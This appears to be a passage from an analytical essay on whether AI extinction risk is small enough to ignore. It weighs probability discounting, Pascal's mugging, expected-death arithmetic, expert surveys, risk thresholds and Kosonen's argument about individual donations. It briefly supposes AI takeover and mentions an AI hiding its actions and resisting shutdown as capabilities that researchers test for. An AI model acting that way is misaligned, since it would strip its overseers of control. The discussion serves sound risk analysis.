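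### Who falls below the cutoff

LeCun puts the risk of extinction from AI below 0.01 percent, which could be above or below the regulators' cutoff of one in a million. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he says that any such number is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, he could ignore the risk.

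Some of the surveyed researchers' estimates may also fall below the cutoff, since at least about one in twenty researchers answered 0 percent. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0 or 1 percent represent tiny fractions of a percent.

Growiec and Prettner's breakdown of the risk shows how confident such a person has to be. Let p₁ be the probability that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people, and p₂ the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions. Let p₃ be the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. Finally, p₄ is the probability that its goals are good at first but later go wrong and cannot be corrected. Then

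p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four are one half, the total is about 19 percent. If p₁ is one half and the others are 1 in 100, the total is about 1 in 10,000. Growiec and Prettner use those numbers to illustrate LeCun's position, though he did not supply them. To get just below one in a million, the last three would have to be 1 in 1,000 each. Someone could hold that view because, for instance, they think people will never hand over important decisions to a machine. But they would have to be 99.9 percent sure of that, and just as sure that an AI which took over anyway would have good goals and keep them.

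### Eight thousand expected deaths in one event

Suppose a reader is that confident and puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, or a hair below. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

A reader who prefers 1 in 10 million still expects 800.

A chemical that gave everyone on Earth an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal cancer would carry the same risk per person, and the same expected number of deaths, as the AI risk. But the chemical would almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, while AI would almost certainly kill nobody and might kill everyone. A discounter with a threshold just above one in a million would have to count the cancers, because some are practically certain to occur, but would give the extinction risk no weight.

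Someone who maximizes expected utility and cares only about the number of present people who die would find the two equally bad, but there are good reasons to think extinction is worse. After 8,000 cancer deaths, humanity would continue, and officials could notice the deaths and ban the chemical. After extinction, there would be no later generations and nobody to correct the mistake. Growiec and Prettner add that births can make up for individual deaths but not for the loss of the whole species. People's willingness to risk their own lives may therefore be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The cancers would leave thousands of grieving families and extinction would leave none, but few people would think this makes up for losing everyone.

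The usual excuse for tolerating a one-in-a-million cancer risk, that removing it could cost more than the $10 it is worth to each person, is also weaker here. A safety measure for AI could protect the whole world at once. If a $1 billion program removed the entire risk, it would cost each person 12.5 cents. (How much any one program would actually reduce the risk is a separate question.)

### "Big bang, low bar"

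The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks people forget this kind of reasoning when they discuss AI. Price (2023) uses his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for a basic rule of safety: "The more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI does today. Price sees no reason not to worry about both.

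Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that how much evidence people demand should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms admit many healthy people with chest pain because sending one heart attack patient home would be much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a real danger from AI would be far worse than worrying about a false one, so the burden of proof falls mainly on those who want to dismiss the danger.

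Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price calls this rate "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

Price's bound is lenient by his own principle. If an airliner carries 150 people, a 1 in 10 million chance of losing them all is 0.000015 expected deaths. The same chance of losing eight billion people is 800 expected deaths. The probability of extinction from AI would have to be about 1 in 500 trillion for the expected deaths to match those of one flight. Price also doesn't say whether his bound applies to each AI system, each year or all of history, which matters because extinction, unlike a flight, can happen only once.

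His principle is harder to dispute. It permits people to ignore a small enough risk, but how small depends on the stakes, as in the official limits for accidents that kill many people at once. An expected utility maximizer can accept this, unlike someone who ignores every probability below a fixed threshold.

Price considers the objection that the principle leads to Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block any project by inventing a big enough disaster. He calls this "a reasonable point" but replies that, in practice, people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny."

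The second reply works against anyone who accepts figures like those in the table. A 5 percent chance of disaster is about as Pascalian as a 5 percent chance of a house fire. But it does nothing for a reader who thinks the experts are wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10 million. Price would ask whether that reader has allowed for being wrong. Suppose the reader has an argument that AI can't cause extinction, but gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the possibility that the argument fails and that 5 percent is the right figure after all. The overall probability is then at least

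0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times the cutoff. To stay below one in a million, the reader must think there is less than a 1 in 50,000 chance that the typical researcher is right.

The first reply helps explain why Pascal may walk away from a stranger in an alley, who has no expertise in magic. But it does not solve the theoretical problem, because an expert could report a tiny but real chance of a vast disaster. And it helps with AI only if AI researchers are experts on extinction, which critics deny.

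### Estimates without data

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Axios reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton estimates the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but that he also said people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling."

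The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how AI Impacts framed its questions. AI Impacts itself discusses a more worrying result from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who gave one group examples of improbable events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X." That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. A reduction that large would bring an estimate of 5 percent well below the regulators' cutoff.

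AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant such tiny chances. A researcher who thought the risk was one in a million but wanted to write a whole number would have put 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers about the same as the others' or somewhat higher. AI Impacts also says it knows of only one observation of the effect. These replies are reasonable, but they show only that the researchers probably meant what they wrote, not that they know how large the risk is.

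So weak evidence may be a better reason than low probability to set the risk aside. This would explain why people take the danger from large asteroids seriously although it is tiny, since astronomers can estimate from craters and telescope surveys how often they hit the Earth. It would also explain why people think Pascal should keep his wallet, since he has no evidence about the mugger's powers.

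Weak evidence for an estimate doesn't show that the true figure is close to zero. If 5 percent is a guess, the right number might be 20 percent as easily as 1 percent. A skeptic may have independent reasons to expect a lower number, and might cut the estimate a hundredfold, to 1 in 2,000, because predictions of doom have usually been wrong. But the skeptic would need a strong separate argument to cut it 50,000-fold, to one in a million.

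In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics but doubts that it will improve itself without human help. He compares the problem to making self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, which biologists have tried to do for seventy years. Living cells prove that this is possible, and biologists can produce many of the components, but they still can't make the components sustain one another. He argues that an AI that continually improves its own ability to improve is a more ambitious goal, with no example in nature. Klainerman calls predictions that human-level AI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible."

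Klainerman's analogy is a reason to doubt a sudden explosion of machine intelligence, but it doesn't justify being 99.9999 percent sure that AI will never cause extinction, and he gives no probability. The 2026 panel's slow scenario is close to what he expects, and even in that scenario the median expert saw a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100. He objects most to sweeping predictions made with "unwarranted certainty," a criticism that would also apply to near-certainty that AI is safe.

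Regulators often respond to weak evidence with caution, as US agencies do when they assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe. Britain's nuclear regulator distrusts predictions of deaths from trivial radiation doses, but that does not mean it considers such deaths impossible.

A government can't avoid guessing either. As AI Impacts points out, a decision to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on how large its benefits and harms will be. Price makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing all seven crew members. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without large statistical trials to settle the question.

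Weak evidence is enough reason to ignore a possibility only if nothing favors it over its opposite. Pascal has no more reason to believe that paying the mugger will bring him vast happiness than vast misery, so the two chances may cancel out. AI is different because researchers can describe how a disaster might happen and look for signs of it. According to Axios, an AI that escaped human control would have to be much better than today's systems at planning far ahead, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. Researchers can test for these abilities. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not make humanity lose control, which is a reason to lower estimates of the risk over the next year or so. Anyone who distrusts today's numbers should be willing to revise them in either direction as the evidence improves.

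The quality of the evidence is therefore a better reason for skepticism about AI risk than a one-in-a-million cutoff. It supports giving little weight to the difference between estimates of 5 and 10 percent, and perhaps paying for research before taking drastic measures. But this argument does not depend on regulators' cutoffs, because those apply to risks an agency has already estimated.

### How much risk economic growth could justify

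Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth, leaving aside what the true probability is. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity. If AI never takes over, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If it takes over and has good goals, consumption grows much faster, for example by 30 percent a year. If it takes over and has bad goals, everyone dies at once and welfare falls to zero.

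Let W₀ be total welfare without a takeover and W₁ total welfare after a good one. If the probability of extinction is p, a takeover has an expected welfare of (1 − p) × W₁. The planner is indifferent when this equals W₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the model measures with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is above 1, utility has an upper limit. The planner also discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year. In the setting that Growiec and Prettner discuss most, risk aversion is 1.5. Their equations then give a W₀ of about 66.429 and a W₁ of about 66.615, so the highest tolerable risk is about 0.0028, or 1 in 360. (Their text prints this as 0.0028 percent, but their table and equations show that it is 0.28 percent.)

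| Relative risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28%, or 1 in 360 |
| 2 | 0.00115%, or about 1 in 87,000 |

A modest change in one assumption thus changes the limit by a factor of almost 40,000. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behavior find such values. They admit that nobody knows whether the same number should be used for risks to the whole species.

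Another assumption, about how far people's consumption exceeds the minimum needed to survive, matters almost as much. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, with risk aversion of 1.5, people already enjoy more than 99 percent of the greatest possible well-being, so AI could add almost nothing. If people started at 100 times the minimum, the same equations would make a risk of about 6 percent tolerable. The discount rate is also controversial. In the main setting, the planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because welfare that far away counts less than 0.3 percent as much as welfare today.

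For these reasons, the model is a poor source for an exact limit, but it shows that under expected utility theory the limit depends on the benefit. If a good AI takeover would bring growth of only 5 percent a year, the highest tolerable risk in the main setting falls from 0.28 to 0.11 percent. If it brought no extra growth, no risk would be worth taking. Even the strictest limit in the table is more than ten times one in a million, but the planner counts that risk in full and accepts it in return for a benefit. The researchers' median risk estimate of 5 percent is about 18 times the limit in the main setting. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

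### Limits in proposals, company policies and law

The planner's limit is a *risk threshold*, a stated maximum for the probability of some harm. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that AI companies define risk thresholds, but did not recommend following them mechanically, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They proposed using risk thresholds mainly to choose *capability thresholds*, the capabilities at which an AI system's developer must add safeguards.

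For example, suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. Suppose also that analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that expert-level help from AI would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. That help would add a yearly risk of about 20 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 500, which is 200 times the limit. The regulator could therefore make the ability to give expert-level help with biological weapons a capability threshold. A company whose system reached it would need safeguards that stopped at least 99.5 percent of the attempts to get that help.

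This kind of risk threshold doesn't imply that smaller risks don't matter. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets one has to weigh the harms against the benefits, consider what safeguards cost and decide how to treat uncertainty. They also note that thresholds in other industries usually set different probabilities for different levels of harm. One drawback is that a company can meet a risk threshold by producing an artificially low estimate. It would be strongly tempted to do so if rewording a question can lower people's answers by a factor of almost a million.

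AI developers have relied on capability thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had increasingly chosen capabilities and did not appear to have clear limits on the probability of harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, matched specific capabilities with safety measures. A developer that releases a system below a capability threshold has not necessarily estimated the chance of a catastrophe, so we can infer little from its decision about which probabilities it would ignore.

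No known law sets a maximum probability for a catastrophe caused by AI. The European Union's AI Act calls for measures against the most serious risks of general-purpose AI to be proportionate and take account of "severity and probability," but it doesn't specify what probability is too high. It does set a threshold for computing power. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Koessler and colleagues regard computing power as a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

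Standards bodies have not settled how much AI risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems, and it lists how much risk to accept as an open problem. Governments may have to act before anyone solves it. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

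## The small effect of any one action on AI extinction risk

A person can accept the experts' estimates of AI risk and still doubt that anything they do will matter. Suppose the chance that AI causes human extinction is 1 in 100, and a donation to safety research would lower this chance by one part in a million. The difference-making probability, which is the probability that this donation changes whether the catastrophe happens, is then

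1/100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

The risk of extinction from AI is 10,000 times the regulators' cutoff of one in a million, but the probability that the donation would prevent extinction is only a hundredth of the cutoff. A higher estimate of the risk wouldn't raise that probability above the cutoff, because even if extinction were otherwise certain, the donation would have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it.

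Someone who maximizes expected utility would still value the donation highly. With eight billion people alive, it saves 80 lives on average, which is worth $800 million at $10 million per death prevented. A discounter with a threshold of one in a million may give it no value.

### What $10,000 might achieve

Kosonen (2023) calls the discounter's objection to longtermism the No Difference Argument. Longtermism is the view that the far future matters most morally. Longtermists reason, she explains, that a vast number of people may live in the future, so even a tiny chance of affecting how their lives go outweighs what we can do for people now. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, she argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine this view.

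Her main example is Shivani, who has $10,000 to give away. If she spends it on bed nets against malaria, she saves 2.5 lives on average. For AI, Kosonen assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next hundred years, and assumes that $1 billion of safety work would reduce that chance by 1 percent. Shivani's share of the $1 billion is 1 in 100,000, so her difference-making probability is

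1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

The table compares AI safety with two other causes. It also shows how many future people there must be, on average, for each donation to do as much good as the bed nets, and how long humanity would have to last to produce them. The times assume a population of 11 billion and 80-year lifespans.

| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Future people needed | Humanity's expected survival must be at least |
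|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |

Some discounters might object that longtermists' arguments rely on unlikely futures with space colonies or billions of digital minds. Kosonen replies that the case for AI safety doesn't. Even if the chance of extinction this century were one in six and the yearly risk never fell, humanity's expected survival would be well over 265 years.

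These figures assume that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 percent, which nobody has measured. If the risk is 5 percent, as the median AI researcher thought, Shivani's chance of making a difference rises to 1 in 200 million. Both figures are far below one in a million but far above Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton therefore could not ignore the chance that her donation to AI safety would make a difference, so the No Difference Argument works only with a much higher threshold, such as the one regulators use.

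### Ignoring the states in which an action matters

A high threshold is not enough by itself. In the opening example, the donation lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.999999 percent. Both probabilities are far above one in a million, so a discounter who ignores only improbable *outcomes* must count the difference between them. Tail discounters might have to count extinction even if it were very improbable because, as Kosonen points out, extinction isn't an extreme outcome if there is a reasonable chance of both a worse future, such as one full of suffering, and a better one.

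To dismiss the donation, the discounter has to ignore improbable *states* of the world:

| | Extinction either way | The donation is decisive | Survival either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Just under 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 99 in 100 |
| Donate | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
| Do nothing | Extinction | Extinction | Survival |

Without the middle column, donating achieves nothing. The bed nets save people in every state, so the discounter would buy bed nets.

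This result depends on dividing the possibilities into these three states. AI could cause extinction in many ways and at many times, and a fine enough division would put every state below the threshold, including those in which humanity survives. Kosonen thinks the least arbitrary method is to group possibilities by how good their outcomes are. But catastrophes differ slightly in how bad they are, for instance because some happen later. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of preventing extinction, spread equally over a million slightly different scenarios. Each scenario has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so the discounter would ignore them all.

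Grouping by value can also lead a discounter to choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. In Kosonen's example, humanity will survive for one billion years on Earth unless a space program extends its life. Two programs cost the same, and their results depend on which of four events occurs:

| Event | Probability | Survival with Program 1 | Survival with Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
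| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Program 1 is better than Program 2 if event B occurs and equally good otherwise. But suppose a discounter compares each program with doing nothing and has a threshold just above 2 percent. The discounter ignores Program 1's 2 percent chance of achieving five billion years, and the remaining possibilities average about 1.03 billion years. With Program 2, the discounter ignores only event C, and the remaining possibilities average about 1.04 billion. The discounter therefore picks Program 2, having counted event B when it brings two billion years but ignored it when it brings five.

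Comparing the options with each other, instead of with doing nothing, can produce circular preferences like those of the airline that removed its backup systems. Kosonen admits that a discounter might still find a better way to divide up states, so she also offers a reply that doesn't depend on the division.

### The asteroid that nobody tries to stop

In Kosonen's Asteroid case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defense systems. Each has a tiny chance of success and costs a little to use, but if enough people use theirs, one of them will probably work.

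Suppose that ten million people each control a launcher with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of hitting the asteroid, and that a launch costs $100. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.3%

But if each of them ignores chances below one in a million, each will see a cost of $100 and no benefit, so nobody will fire and everyone will die. Derek Parfit called situations like this Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by those same standards. This can happen even if nobody is selfish and all ten million care equally about everyone on Earth.

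People who maximize expected utility would avoid this disaster. Even someone who expects everyone else to fire should fire too. The extra launch matters only if all the others miss, so it has about a 1 in 300 million chance of being decisive. With eight billion lives at stake, the launch still saves 27 people on average for $100.

### What people can do together

Kosonen argues that discounters can escape the dilemma only by considering whether a whole group of people has a large enough chance of making a difference. They could lower their thresholds until the dilemma no longer arises. Or they could treat everyone's choices as if one person faced them all in turn, much as Monton and N. J. J. Smith already recommend for one person's repeated choices.

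On Kosonen's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If 100,000 people give $10,000 each, a discounter with a threshold of one in a million would have to count their combined effect. Lewis similarly points out that people can divide a sensible safety program into parts so small that a discounter would reject every one. Kosonen concludes that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism either way, because discounters who consider the group can't dismiss AI safety, and those who refuse to do so are left with a theory on which the asteroid would be allowed to hit.

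Her argument is weaker for AI than for the asteroid. The people with launchers will almost certainly succeed if they all act, while $1 billion of AI safety work, on her cautious figures, will almost certainly change nothing. Discounters who all ignored AI risk would therefore give up much less than if they all ignored the asteroid. Buffon could ignore even the group's chance of success, which is a tenth of his threshold. But if the risk is 5 percent and a worldwide effort could halve it, the group has a 1 in 40 chance of saving humanity, which no discounter could ignore.

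The size of the risk therefore still matters, because a group's chance of preventing a catastrophe can't exceed the chance of the catastrophe happening. The same limit keeps Kosonen's principle from helping Pascal's mugger. He either has magical powers or doesn't, however many people pay him, so their chances don't add up as the launchers' do. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10 million could likewise ignore it, even after considering everyone's efforts.

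It is also unclear why a group's chances should matter to one person who can't control the group. Kosonen mentions several possible reasons. The philosopher Julia Nefsky holds that an act can help bring about a result even if it makes no difference to whether the result happens, provided the result is still uncertain and depends on how many people act. Rule-consequentialists say everyone should follow the rule that has the best consequences if people accept it, and a rule of firing at asteroids would be a good one. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, and one person's decision to fire is evidence that the others will fire too, but only if the people with launchers think alike.

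Deciding who belongs to the group is harder still. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, animals, aliens or AI systems. She also notes that, under the principle, what a person should do depends on choices that faraway strangers face. With the numbers above, the principle permits someone with the only launcher in the world to ignore a 1 in 2 million chance of saving everyone. Strangely, if ten million other people have launchers too, it requires that person to fire, even though their chance of saving everyone is then only about 1 in 300 million.

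A smaller group would make people's decisions depend less on strangers, but it would bring back the original problem. Suppose asteroids threaten many planets and each planet has one unreliable launcher. If the people on each planet consider only their own planet, none of them will act, though together they could probably have saved at least one planet. Nobody knows how many others face similar choices, or whether those who won't act should count. Kosonen leaves these questions open. They are more of a problem for the discounter than for her, since a person who gives every chance its full weight doesn't need the principle.

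### What regulators test

To support the No Difference Argument with regulators' practice, a discounter would need to find agencies that waive a precaution because it will probably make no difference. The main rules, which set limits for waste sites, food additives, airliners and chemical plants, instead apply to the risk from a whole source or a type of failure. Even the level at which Britain's nuclear inspectors stop seeking improvements applies to the estimated risk from a site, not to the chance that an inspector will prevent an accident.

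If the whole risk from a source is below a cutoff, so is the effect of any action on that source. But an action's effect can be below the cutoff even when the whole risk is above it. Suppose a waste site gives a neighbor a 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of cancer, and 10,000 barrels contribute equally to it. Removing one barrel lowers the neighbor's risk by only 1 in 10 million. The cleanup crew still can't use the small effect of each barrel to justify leaving them all in place. If the EPA required the total risk to be no more than 1 in a million, the crew would have to remove all but ten.

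By most estimates, AI is like this waste site in that the total risk is far above the cutoff, but each person can remove only a tiny part of it. If we accept those estimates, the agencies' cutoffs don't support ignoring each person's contribution to reducing the risk.

British rules for chemical plants do consider precautions one at a time, but they compare each one's cost with its benefit instead of applying a minimum probability. Suppose the valve in the earlier example lowered the yearly chance of a 50-death accident by only 1 in 10 million, instead of 1 in 100,000. Over thirty years it would still be worth about £250. An operator who could fit it for £100 should do so, although the chance that it would ever prevent an accident is only 3 in a million. If the reduction were a hundred times smaller, the valve would be worth about £2.50, and the operator could refuse to buy it because of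 its cost.

### Voting, seat belts and reactors

Voting raises the same problem outside regulation. Lewis cites an estimate that one vote decides an election of n voters with a probability of k/n, with k between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. With 50 million voters and a k of 5, the chance is 1 in 10 million. If the better government would be worth $100 to each of 70 million people, a vote for it is worth $700 on average to the country, though almost nothing to the voter. Lewis therefore compares voting to charity. But if people should ignore chances below one in a million, this reason for voting fails in every election with more than ten million voters. Lewis says signing petitions, joining protests and giving up meat raise the same kind of problem.

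A discounter might answer that people vote out of civic duty. That may be true of many voters, but it would be odd if those who vote to get a better government had no good reason to vote.

In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) thinks it is difficult to find a view that undermines the case for the usual longtermist projects without also undermining the case for wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. He calls it naive to insist that reducing extinction risk should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion, but equally naive to call longtermists "victims of Pascal's Mugging."

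Someone who discounts tiny probabilities can reply that his examples differ from extinction. Seat belts and pilots' precautions are almost certain to save lives because people make so many trips, and accident records can confirm this. A national election happens only once, but the voters together are certain to decide it, and past results show how often elections are close.

Reactors are a better comparison, because the accident may never happen. Suppose each of 400 reactors has a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a terrible accident, and a safer design would halve that chance. Using the design everywhere for sixty years would have about a 1 in 800 chance of preventing an accident. That is small but far above one in a million, and engineers can test many of a reactor's parts.

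Extinction can happen only once, so there is no record of how often it happens. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this difficulty for all catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, and rely instead on statistical models, trends in technology, and near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. A discounter could therefore take small chances into account only when they belong to a policy with a known and substantial effect. They could then wear a seat belt and vote, but refuse to donate to AI safety.

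This may be the kind of view that Kokotajlo finds difficult to construct. Its weakness is that the discounter still has to say which actions belong to the same policy. A donation to one laboratory could count as part of a policy that will probably achieve nothing, or as part of everything people do this century to prevent extinction, which could change the risk by several percentage points. The lack of records makes that effect harder to estimate without making it smaller.

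A tiny probability of making a difference may be a good sign. Lewis observes that a safety system has an intolerable weak point if a hero has to prevent disaster at the last moment. In a good system, many people each reduce the risk slightly, and one person's mistake is not fatal. He hopes that work on extinction risk can become like this. Each person's work will then almost certainly not be decisive, but their combined work will make humanity much safer.

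### Donors and governments

The No Difference Argument is much weaker for a government than for Shivani. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. The US federal government spent roughly $6 trillion in 2022, 600 million times Shivani's budget, and it can pass laws that last for generations.

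The table extends Kosonen's figures to larger sums. It assumes that ten times the money always achieves ten times as much, which is probably too optimistic for the largest sums.

| Spending on AI safety | Difference-making probability if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | If the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
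| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |

A very rich donor can also have a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, and Kosonen adds that some people may have a large enough chance through their work, even if they don't through their donations.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. They combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and conclude that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. A program that lowered that chance from 1 percent to 0.999 percent would save an average of 3,400 lives among 340 million Americans, worth $34 billion. The estimates are uncertain, but the program would still be worth $3.4 billion if the danger were a tenth as large.

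Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument asks too much of a democracy, because it would have governments place extreme burdens on people today for minuscule reductions in risk. Cost-benefit analysis limits spending without ignoring any probability. If a program lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, it saves an expected 3.4 Americans now alive. The government could reasonably pay up to $34 million for it and refuse to pay $1 billion.

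On Kosonen's figures, a discounter with a threshold of one in a million would tell Shivani that her $10,000 donation can do nothing about AI, and would tell Congress that $1 billion can do some good. Yet Congress could raise the $1 billion by taxing 100,000 people $10,000 each.
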